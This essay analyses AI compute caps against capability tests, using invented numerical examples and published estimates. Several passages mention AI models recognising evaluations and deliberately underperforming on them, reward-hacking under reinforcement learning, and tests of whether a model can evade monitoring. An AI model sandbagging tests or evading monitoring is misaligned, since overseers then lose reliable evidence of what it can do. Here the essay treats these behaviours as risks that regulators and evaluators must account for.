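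Diminishing returns to inference compute do not by themselves put a ceiling on a model's score. Suppose each tenfold increase in inference compute adds five points. The second five points then take ten times as much compute as the first, but a developer with enough money can still pass any given level. There is a ceiling only if the gains eventually stop, for example because the model lacks knowledge that no number of extra attempts would supply.

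The American state laws and MIRI's draft treaty count pre-training and post-training together. This limits their total, but the developer can still choose how to divide it between them and which abilities to develop in post-training.

### Two models at the same cap

An invented example shows how far apart two legal models can be. Let G be the compute a developer spends on general training and S the compute it spends on training for one field. The model's score in that field is

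20 × log₁₀(G / 10^23) + 15 × log₁₀(1 + S / 10^22),

and danger begins at a score of 60. Two companies each use exactly the 10^25 FLOP that the cap allows:

| | General training | Specialist training | Cyberattack score | Biology score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 × 10^24 | 10^24 on hacking tasks | 69 | 39 |
| Model B | 6 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 on biological data | 36 | 75 |

An inspector who counts operations would find no difference between the two. Model A is dangerous in cyberattack and Model B in biology.

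Compute used at inference also raises some capabilities more than others. Suppose that in cyberattack each tenfold increase in the number of attempts adds another ten points, because a program can check whether an attack worked. With 1,000 attempts per task instead of one, Model B's cyberattack score rises from 36 to 66, although nobody trained it for hacking. Checking a result in biology often requires a laboratory experiment, so extra attempts would help much less.

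The right level for the cap depends on what developers do with the inputs it leaves free:

| What developers do | Training compute at which the cyberattack score reaches 60 |
|---|---|
| General training only, one attempt | 10^26 FLOP |
| 40% of compute on hacking tasks, one attempt | About 4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 40% of compute on hacking tasks, 1,000 attempts | About 5 × 10^23 FLOP |

Officials who had tested only general models, with one attempt per task, would set the cap nearly 200 times too high.

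Real models also differ in what they are good at. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5, its largest pre-trained model at the time, worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

### Reasoning training

The best-documented substitute for pre-training is reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length before it answers. In a post written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI compares scores before and after such training:

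| Model | Test | Before | After | Compute for reasoning training, relative to pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, then o1-high | GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 48% | 77% | Probably under 10% |
| GPT-4o, then o1-high | MATH Level 5 (hard competition problems) | 50% | 95% | Probably under 10% |
| DeepSeek R1-Zero | AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition) | 10% | 71% | About 20% |

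Epoch AI thinks the scores would barely have changed if OpenAI had spent the same extra compute on more pre-training. A regulator who adds up all training FLOP would find that the total had risen by at most a tenth.

OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, and the compute figure is a guess by outsiders. The o1 results also combine the new training with longer reasoning during the test, so they don't show the effect of either alone. R1-Zero is clearer evidence because its scores come from the beginning and end of one reinforcement-learning run.

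A 2023 review by Davidson and colleagues, written before reasoning models existed, estimated that various enhancements after pre-training were equivalent to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning techniques alone let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. In its example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of reasoning training give the same result as $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of older post-training. If compute falls in proportion to cost, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP to train would take about 1.1 × 10^25. Epoch's estimate rests on limited data and differs between benchmarks.

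Each earlier generation of GPT used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which was released earlier the same year. GPT-5 still outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. A cap just below GPT-4.5's compute would therefore probably have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 because post-training brought better returns and because pressure from competitors left no time to apply the new post-training methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size.

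These figures cover only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. A limit on the compute used in each run would not have restricted most of those experiments.

The amount of compute used for reasoning training may not stay small. According to Epoch AI, it has grown about tenfold every three to five months. At a tenfold increase every four months, it would go from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months. From then on, a cap on total training compute would restrict reasoning training directly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could not sustain that growth for more than a year or two.

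Reasoning training also seems to need a good base model. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow points to open-source experiments in which reinforcement learning works much better on models with more pre-training. To that extent, limiting pre-training also limits what reasoning training can achieve. Experience so far suggests that reasoning training weakened compute limits by roughly a factor of ten within about a year, and that a further factor of ten would cost developers far more.

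### More attempts and more copies

A developer can also improve results by letting a finished model try a task many times. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, measured this on programming problems. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts passed the tests. Apart from one extra term, their formula is

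−ln Q = A × C^(−a) × k^(−b),

where Q is the share of problems solved, C is training compute, and A, a and b are positive constants fitted to the results.

Suppose that a = 0.15 and b = 0.3, which are invented values, and that a model solves 30% of problems at the first attempt. A model trained with a hundredth of the compute would solve 9% at the first attempt, 30% within ten attempts and 55% within 100. These figures leave out the extra term, which reflects Krajewski and colleagues' finding that additional attempts help more when a model has had more training. With that term included, the weaker model would need more than ten attempts to reach 30%. The full formula was wrong by less than three percentage points on average when tested on results that had not been used to fit it.

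Repeated attempts are useful only to someone who can recognise a success. Programmers can run tests, and an attacker can see whether an exploit gave access to the target system. A person trying to develop a pathogen cannot check a thousand candidate procedures nearly as easily. A single cap on training compute therefore leaves more room for growth in some dangerous abilities, such as hacking, than in others, such as pathogen development.

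In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly or reasons at length. These figures are illustrative, not measured. None of the compute thresholds Ansari reviews in the EU, the United States and Britain carries any duty related to inference.

Developers have plenty of compute to use for inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported training-to-inference compute ratio of about one to four and predicts that the inference share will grow.

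The same chips can also run many copies of a model at once. A dense model with 400 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10^11 FLOP to write each token, so one copy writing 100 tokens a second uses 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. At their rated speed, 16,000 A100 chips could train such a model in twelve weeks and then run about 62,000 copies of it. The real number would be much lower, because chips fall far short of their rated speed when writing text, but it could still be in the thousands. That many copies could search thousands of programs for flaws in parallel, but they could not take a step that no single copy can manage even after many attempts.

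A regulator could also try to limit inference, as Aguirre's cap on the speed of running systems does. Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that the technology underlying fifteen of them is already in commercial use. In these ratings, Ansari assumes a cooperative company and users of low or medium skill. Ansari judges none of the twenty adequate against a state that runs the models itself. Fine-tuning can remove controls built into a model, and a cloud provider's controls don't apply to a model that people run on their own computers.

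### Distillation and better data

Developers now routinely use distillation, which gives a student model ability that its own FLOP count doesn't reflect. Epoch AI notes that Meta distilled its small and medium Llama 4 models from a larger model, Behemoth.

Distillation is less of a problem for a universal cap than for a reporting trigger. If everyone obeys the cap, any new teacher is within it, so a student can't inherit abilities from a model above the limit. The exceptions are teachers that predate the cap or were trained in secret. However, distillation reduces the compute needed to use permitted abilities. If the student needs a tenth of the teacher's compute per token, the same chips can run ten times as many copies.

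The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a student model that stays under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP while nearly matching its teacher. It adds that avoiding regulation this way might not work, because the AI Act also lets regulators classify a model by indicators and benchmarks. A cap written only in FLOP would need a similar clause or a rule that counts the teacher's compute.

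Developers also use models to write training text. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating text with the stronger GPT-4o took compute equal to about 25% of that used in pre-training, an unusually high share. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used models to produce practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Some developers train a reward model to grade answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their system's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Epoch AI notes that current rules count none of the compute behind reward models.

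Cleaner human-written text also works. Patel and Han found that data explains most recent gains in pre-training efficiency, which suggests that cleaner text matters a great deal. Removing duplicates and low-quality pages takes little compute compared with training.

All these choices produce large differences in how much performance models get from their compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated these differences for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. After they allowed for the developer and the release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of a given amount of compute as models at the 10th. On hard mathematics problems, the gap was 186-fold. Mertens and colleagues suspect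 that some developers targeted mathematics, which would mean that developers can raise efficiency more for one capability than for others.

These factors probably overstate the true differences. The analysis estimates compute as six times parameters times tokens, which leaves out the compute used by any teacher model or any model that wrote the training text, so a model like phi-4 looks more efficient than it was.

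### Tools

Giving a model tools can make it more capable without any further training. Anthropic's Claude Code connects the company's general model to a programmer's files and software, which makes it a far more capable coding assistant. Epoch AI also shows that OpenAI's o3 scores much higher with tools than without. Adding a search engine, a code interpreter or a memory that lasts between sessions does not change a model's training FLOP count.

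Hooker (2024) notes in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that some models accept whole books as part of a question, so a user can give the model specialised biological data that it never saw in training. Search tools similarly add to risks that depend on recent information, such as details of newly discovered software flaws.

Customers can add tools to a model long after training, in combinations the developer never tested. A limit based on tests of the model alone would need a margin for tools added later. That margin is hard to estimate because the tools keep improving.

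### Specialised biological models

President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set different compute thresholds for different kinds of model. The general threshold was 10^26 operations, but the threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as protein or DNA sequences, was 10^23. Biological models typically need far less compute than general language models, so one with worrying abilities could have stayed a thousandfold below the general threshold.

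A model called xTrimoPGLM soon exceeded the lower threshold about sixfold, and many others came within a factor of ten of it, yet Hooker saw no sign that these models were clearly riskier than earlier ones. The lower threshold also applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, so a developer who kept such sequences below half of the training data would have faced only the general threshold. The lower threshold probably would not have covered Galactica-120B, a model for scientific work that can handle biological sequences although they made up only part of its training data.

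The choice is harsher for a cap. A general limit of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP would leave specialised biological models practically unrestricted. Lowering it to 10^23 to restrict these models would forbid nearly every model large enough for the EU to regard as general-purpose. MIRI's prohibition at 10^24 would still allow a model the size of xTrimoPGLM, at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors would have to approve a run of that size in advance, so protection would depend on their judgement of its data and purpose.

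Separate caps for each field would track the risks more closely, but someone would have to define the fields and choose a number for each. Separate caps would also miss risks that come from combining models. A general model within its own cap could operate a biological model within another, and the two together might do what neither can do alone. Hooker points out that existing rules don't say whether to add up the compute of several models that work as one system.

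### Hooker's argument

Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the fullest case against compute thresholds. She was writing about reporting triggers, but her premises apply with more force to a cap:

1. A compute threshold reduces risk only if compute is a good guide to risk.
2. Compute alone does not determine performance, because better data, training methods and network designs can replace it.
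3. Much of what raises a model's ability happens after training and adds little or nothing to the count.
4. Nobody can reliably predict which abilities appear at which amount of compute, so nobody can justify a particular number.
5. The laws don't define precisely which operations count, which gives developers room to manipulate the total.

She concludes that the thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

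The evidence on reasoning training, inference and tools has strengthened her third premise considerably since 2024. Her evidence for the second is more mixed. She notes that Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion, and that Llama 3 with 8 billion beats Falcon with 180 billion. On a public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. But these comparisons are based on size, not training compute. By the usual formula, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 22 times as many tokens uses as much training compute as one with 176 billion. Some of the small models' progress came from longer training, which a compute cap would count.

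Hooker adds that many published scaling laws are based on fewer than 100 models. Programming ability has followed a regular curve across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while some other abilities have improved erratically. Policymakers usually need forecasts that span several years and large increases in compute, and small errors accumulate over that range.

Her fifth premise is partly about how the laws are drafted, and better drafting could fix some of the problems it raises. For example, she asks whether to count every part of a model that activates only some of its parameters for each token, and recommends counting all the compute spent on training it. She also gives the example of an ensemble, in which several separately trained models answer together. Counting only the largest model would understate what the ensemble can do.

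Hooker has since restated her case in *On the slow death of scaling*, according to Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*.

### Has the frontier followed compute?

Defenders of compute thresholds answer that dangerous abilities will appear first in the strongest models, which have been the ones with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) makes this case but accepts that small models sometimes beat larger ones. Like Heim and Koessler, it proposes using compute only as a first filter.

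Mertens and colleagues found that compute explains only 32% of the differences in performance across all 809 models, but 80–90% of performance among the best models. Between the first and last periods of their data, the compute of the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold, while progress shared by all developers was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. On hard mathematics problems, compute still explains about 73% of the latest top model's performance.

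By contrast, the compute that the ten major developers needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a lower level of ability, fell about 50-fold over the same period. The fall was almost 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included. Compute therefore predicted who would reach a new level first much better than it predicted who could reach that level later.

The data end in March 2025, when GPT-4.5 was the top-scoring model. GPT-5 came out that August, performed better than GPT-4.5 on many tasks, and probably used less training compute. It is one exception, and Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5, but a cap has to work for exceptions too.

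The Apple study counters part of Hooker's fourth premise. Krajewski and colleagues trained models in 130 experiments and found that accuracy (Q) on twelve benchmarks rose with training compute (C) along a simple curve, −ln Q = A / C^α, where A and α are constants for each benchmark. They fitted the curve to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict results for runs up to 6.7 times as large. The average error was about two percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems.

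Performance on particular tasks can be predictable, at least over short extrapolations and with a fixed recipe. The study's largest model had 17 billion parameters and was trained on 350 billion tokens, which took about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The 10^26 FLOP threshold in the American laws is nearly 3,000 times higher. The study's two data mixtures were also fixed in advance. A developer can use such a curve to plan its next model, but an official choosing a cap would need to know what other developers could achieve with recipes they haven't tried yet. None of the benchmarks measures capability in cyberattacks or dangerous biology.

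### What a cap does to the correlation

Even a strong correlation between compute and capability may weaken once a cap is in force, partly because compute has dominated by varying so much, and a cap would limit that variation. Mertens and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The 5,000-fold growth in compute at the frontier therefore added about 2.9, while the 41-fold gap in efficiency between models is equivalent to about 1.3.

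If a cap held every leading developer to the same compute, the 2.9 would disappear but the 1.3 would remain. If the typical model at the cap scored 50%, an efficient one would score about 65% and an inefficient one about 35%. Compute would not explain any of this variation, although it explained most of the earlier differences.

The cap would also change what developers do. While compute is available, adding more is often the simplest way to improve a model, and developers can postpone other improvements. GPT-4.5 fits this pattern, since its performance relative to its compute was lower than usual for OpenAI's models in the analysis by Mertens and colleagues. A company that can't buy more compute for training will move money and researchers into data, reinforcement learning and tools, and will tend to favour whatever the rule doesn't count. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds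 that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that startups, universities and Chinese companies already have incentives to use less compute, and that even reporting thresholds add to these incentives. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) warns that developers may game a threshold instead of reducing risk. A cap gives developers a much stronger reason to game the limit, because exceeding it is forbidden and not just inconvenient.

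A regulator who looked only at models built before a cap would therefore underestimate the best model built under it. Suppose efficiency among developers at the cap follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the 41-fold gap that Mertens and colleagues found. One model in a hundred would then get at least 29 times as much out of its compute as the typical model. A cap that keeps the typical model just below the danger point would be at least 29 times too high for such a model. The calculation is rough, since some of the 41-fold gap reflects skill at one benchmark, but it leaves out any efficiency improvements that developers would make because of the cap.

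How far developers could go without more compute is uncertain. *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary of the work by Gundlach and colleagues, attributes 91% of the efficiency gains at 2025 compute levels to changes whose benefit grows with scale, and a cap would stop that growth. But in the model of AI progress in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), the returns to raw compute shrink over time, until even the companies that spend the most gain little advantage in capability. If that is right, forbidding larger runs would do developers little harm but would also do little to hold capability down. Neither result rules out large gains from inputs that need hardly any training compute, such as cleaner data and better tools.

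## One limit or several tests

Tests can distinguish a model trained on hacking tasks from a harmless one with the same FLOP count, but only after someone has trained both. Proposals for deciding whether development may go ahead differ mainly in how they address this limitation.

### Four proposals

MIRI would prefer to limit capability directly but accepts compute as a substitute. Under its draft treaty, the amount of compute usually determines what is allowed, although the treaty's technical body can grant exceptions.

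Heim and Koessler would use compute only to select models for testing, and the tests would then determine what the developer has to do.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. But he wants to slow development, and he outlines a law with five principles. Three concern oversight. Companies would assess risks before they train a new frontier model, use it internally or release it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the model, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.

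The other two would restrict development itself. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that under one, a much more capable model could not be used to help build later frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Under the other, which Amodei prefers to caps on compute, the authorities could block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. An agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei suggests no values.

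Amodei's rule requires measuring both what a model can do and how well its developer can control and protect it. A developer may go ahead with a model above the threshold if the safeguards are good enough, so in principle the rule doesn't forbid any level of capability.

An earlier legislative framework from Anthropic covered only developers that trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. According to The Decoder, Anthropic wanted to eventually replace the compute threshold with capability thresholds, because the compute needed for a dangerous model will probably fall.

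A figure from Kaplan also counts against a compute limit. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese outlet IT之家, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, many of them far less. A cap at that level, which the American state laws use, would not have restricted most of them.

The Institute for Progress proposes incentives for companies to move compute and staff, which would apply only above thresholds for one ability, automated AI research. This spares companies below the thresholds, but when officials must act depends heavily on how they measure that ability. Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), yet Amodei says today's AI cannot build its own successor. Officials would already have to act if the threshold were 80% of code,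 but not if it were a model that works without people.

### Five criteria

A useful measure would be known before training, hard to manipulate, checkable by a rival, close to the harm, and cheap for harmless work. None of the proposed measures does well on all five:

| | Known before training | Hard to manipulate | Checkable by a rival | Close to the harm | Cheap for harmless work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
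| Cap on training compute | Yes | Partly | Better than the others | No | No, for large models |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | No | Partly | With difficulty | Yes | Mostly |
| Thresholds for automated AI research | No | No | With difficulty | For one danger | Yes, outside AI companies |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | No | Partly | From usage records | For one danger | Yes |

Knowing compute in advance matters because officials can refuse a training run before it starts, when refusal costs much less. By the time a test blocks a model, even one saved partway through training, its developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. The company then has a strong reason to dispute the result, and officials know how much money their decision will cost.

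Companies can manipulate both compute figures and test results. A company can hide compute in another account or another model. To make a model seem less capable, it could train the model to do badly on the test or give it poor tools. Newer models are also better at recognising evaluations, which can distort the results. Kaplan says this complicates the interpretation of Anthropic's own safety scores. A test can show that a model is able to carry out an attack, but not that it is unable to, because a model that fails might succeed with more attempts or better instructions.

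Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write a risk-report requirement that a reluctant company would find hard to game. He accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeping a different one as its real policy. He points out that leading developers already test their models before release, so a law requiring testing would change little unless somebody other than the developer could act on the results.

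A rival country would find it harder to check a capability test than to count chips, because it would need access to the model and both sides would have to agree on the test. A good test of cyberattack or biological weapons capabilities contains knowledge that neither government wants to give away. Access is difficult even within one country. Mowshowitz reports that companies have not given their embedded evaluators the full access they promised, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

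Compute does worst on closeness to the harm, so a compute cap forbids large models even when they are harmless. Testing a harmless model takes only some of its developer's time and money. A long list of tests can be a serious expense for a small developer, but a compute filter like Heim and Koessler's would exempt most small developers.

### Two models

Suppose a regulator uses 10^25 FLOP either as a cap or as the filter that selects models for testing. A small model has used 4 × 10^24 FLOP, much of it for reinforcement learning on hacking tasks, and can carry out a complete cyberattack. A large general model would need 3 × 10^25 FLOP and would turn out to have no dangerous ability. The proposals lead to these results:

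| Rule | Small model, dangerous in cyberattack | Large model, harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap alone | Allowed | Never trained |
| Compute filter, then tests | Not selected for testing | Tested, then allowed |
| Capability thresholds with matching safety | Blocked unless its safeguards are good enough | Allowed |
| Thresholds for automated AI research | Unaffected | Unaffected |

The compute cap would allow the small, harmful model and block the large, harmless one. People would discover the first mistake when the small model caused harm, but they wouldn't discover the second, because nobody would build the large model. A regulator would therefore get little evidence that the cap is too low, and after several years without incident, the cap's supporters and critics could both claim they had been right.

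MIRI's draft would do better than a cap alone. If the small model were scaled down to the draft's numbers, it would fall in the monitored band, where MIRI already relies on inspectors to judge capability.

Capability thresholds classify both models correctly, but only if someone tests the small one. Amodei's law would apply to frontier companies and not to smaller ones, so if a small company trained the hacking model, the regulator might never learn of it. Even if the model were tested and failed, it would still exist and thieves could steal it. This may be why the plan also includes risk assessments before training and, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), simulated attacks on the protection of model parameters and trade secrets.

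Limits on prediction error, such as the one in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, can fail in the same ways. GPT-4.5 had a log-perplexity of 0.876, against 0.902 for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. A limit between these values would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scores higher on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (149 against 137).

According to IT之家's summary of his article, Kaplan therefore wants to combine several measures: capability benchmarks on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research, embedded auditors, and a waiting period before a new model helps build its successor.

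He worries partly that a limit on pre-training alone could make models less safe. Developers would rely more on reinforcement learning, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase a score instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's automated tests, models with more pre-training showed somewhat less misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, and the larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. The difference is small, and some of it may be due to models recognising the tests.

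### What a waiting period adds

Amodei's proposed wait gives people time to study a model before it helps to make a stronger one. The wait applies whether or not anyone has found a dangerous ability. Freedom Bunker reports that he compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away.

If AI systems could produce a stronger successor every two months, there would be nine generations in 18 months. Making each new model wait 60 to 90 days before it could start work would lengthen the cycle to four or five months, leaving about four generations. Anthropic is trying a voluntary wait of 14 days, which would leave about seven. The effect would probably be smaller in each case, because the company's staff and older models could keep working during the wait.

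The wait applies only to a model that is much more capable than existing ones, so a company might avoid it by improving its models in small steps. For example, if only an increase of ten points on some index triggered the wait, a company could make three models, each five points better than the one before, and use each immediately. Comparing every model with the last one that completed a wait would prevent this.

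Larsen and Dean suggest that auditors could use compute disclosures to check compliance with a wait. But an auditor would still have to decide whether a job counted as safety work, which Amodei would exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that under the voluntary version, Anthropic decides for itself what counts.

### Combining tests

A regulator with several tests needs a rule for mixed results. Suppose three tests look for the same danger, and a model fails a test if it shows the dangerous ability. Each test misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 5% of harmless ones, and the errors are independent. The rules then perform as follows:

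| Rule | Dangerous models allowed | Harmless models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Use one test only | 20% | 5% |
| Block a model that fails any of the three | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Block a model that fails at least two | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| Block only a model that fails all three | 48.8% | 0.01% |

Requiring a model to pass all three tests lets through only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of dangerous models, but it also blocks nearly three times as many harmless ones as a single test, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Blocking a model only if it fails at least two tests lets through fewer dangerous models than a single test and also blocks fewer harmless ones.

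Whether the strict rule is better than the two-failure rule depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and how common dangerous models are. If 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, the strict rule prevents about one more dangerous release and blocks about 12 more harmless models. It is the better rule if a dangerous release is more than about 13 times as bad as blocking a harmless model. If only one model in 100 is dangerous, a dangerous release has to be about 140 times as bad. The strict rule would still be the obvious choice for a danger on the scale of a pandemic.

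The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the tests fail independently. If 5% of dangerous models detect every test and underperform on it, adding tests cannbring the share of missed models no lower than 5%. Three tests under the strict rule would then miss 5.8% of dangerous models instead of 0.8%. The regulator would gain more from a different kind of evidence, such as an auditor's access to the training data, than from a fourth test of the same type.

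A compute filter in front of the tests has a similar effect. Suppose 10% of dangerous models use too little compute to reach the filter. Even with the strict rule afterwards, the regulator misses 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.008, or about 11% of dangerous models, and nearly all of these are models that nobody tested. Lowering the filter would help much more than improving the tests, but it would require testing more harmless models. For Heim and Koessler's approach to work, the regulator has to set the filter well below the compute of any model likely to be dangerous and lower it as methods improve.

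### How an average can hide a danger

Instead of applying separate tests, a regulator might combine the results in one index. Suppose four tests score models from 0 to 100, danger begins at 60 in any field, and the rule forbids an average above 50:

| | Cyberattack | Biology | Persuasion | AI research | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist model | 85 | 30 | 35 | 30 | 45 | Allowed |
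| Balanced model | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | Blocked |

The specialist is dangerous in cyberattack, but its low scores elsewhere bring down the average. The rule blocks the balanced model even though it stays below the danger level in every field. To stop every model that reaches 60 in one field, the regulator would have to set the limit on the average at 15, because the other three scores might be zero, and almost any useful model would exceed that limit.

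Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem, but it amounts to requiring a model to pass every test. A model that scores 59 in all four fields would still pass, though someone could combine moderate skill in several fields in a single attack. An index can serve as an additional warning in such cases. An index is also better for tracking the overall pace of progress than for assessing a particular danger, which may be why Kaplan includes one among his measures but doesn't rely on it alone.

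The law could require developers to stay under a compute cap and also pass separate tests. The cap would limit models nobody can test yet, and the tests would catch dangerous models below it. A harmless model above the cap would still be illegal unless the law allowed exceptions, and someone would have to grant the exception before there was a finished model to test.

### Concentrated power and captured regulators

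Some critics object to any binding limit because it gives power to whoever enforces it. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, makes this argument against Amodei's plan in Freedom Bunker's report. He says Amodei devotes pages to making AI trustworthy but never addresses how to make the officials who could switch it off trustworthy.

The usual safeguard is procedure. In Hot Air's summary of the plan, the government could block a model only through a defined administrative process. Amodei also compares his proposals to existing regulation of dangerous products. In an essay earlier in the year, he used the American aviation regulator as a model and argued that frontier AI should have to pass technical tests, as aircraft do. But aviation officials can draw on decades of accidents and agreed engineering standards. An official judging whether a model's safeguards match its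 capabilities has far less to go on, and so more discretion.

An advantage of a fixed compute cap, such as 10^24 FLOP, is that officials have little discretion to apply it to one company and not another. The exceptions and approvals in MIRI's proposal restore some of that discretion. The joint consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues propose would concentrate power much more, because it alone could train the strongest models.

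A related objection is that the leading companies would write the rules to suit themselves. Le Pogam thinks that firms with many lawyers would shut others out. Hot Air argues that the evaluators would come from a network of organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. The article is openly hostile to the company, but the concern is reasonable. Few people can test frontier models well, and many of them have worked for the developers or taken their money.

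Supporters can answer that the plan applies only to frontier companies, so a start-up would have no duties under it until it reached the frontier. The plan also lacks two protections that an industry usually wants from regulation. Amodei would let states go further than federal law in most areas, and a company that followed the law would still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz, who criticises much of the essay, agrees with both points.

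That answers the accusation that Anthropic wants legal protection, but not that it would be judged by friendly evaluators. Independent funding and several competing evaluators would help. A compute limit has less of this problem, because people with no connection to the AI industry can learn to count chips.

Anthropic's delay of pre-training shows why critics want more than promises. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, but points out that no outsider saw the original date or can confirm when pre-training starts. The company had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market listing documents before Amodei presented the delay as a safety measure. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei, too, considers voluntary measures insufficient and wants the law to require compliance.

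### Countries outside the limit

Amodei's first reason against a pause is that other countries may carry on and take the lead, which is also the most common objection to any national limit. Freedom Bunker reports his view that leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

ChinaTalk argues that the American lead is harder to lose than it appears. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They train on the outputs of American models, copy proven methods, and sometimes buy the same training environments more cheaply. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions on compute or research methods would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. If American companies instead held back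 finished models for six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the true gap might widen.

This depends on China staying short of chips and on how much its companies gain by following. Amodei would combine his rules with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres. Mowshowitz thinks America's lead is larger than Amodei believes, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every country.

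Even by a generous estimate, the lead is little more than a year. That is enough for a 90-day wait, and perhaps for the year's delay that the AI Futures Project hopes to gain from compute reallocation. A decade-long ceiling would outlast that lead, which is why MIRI's treaty needs China as well as the United States. Amodei's capability thresholds could have the same problem. If safety research needed three years to justify the next model, American companies would have to wait that long, and foreign competitors could overtake them.
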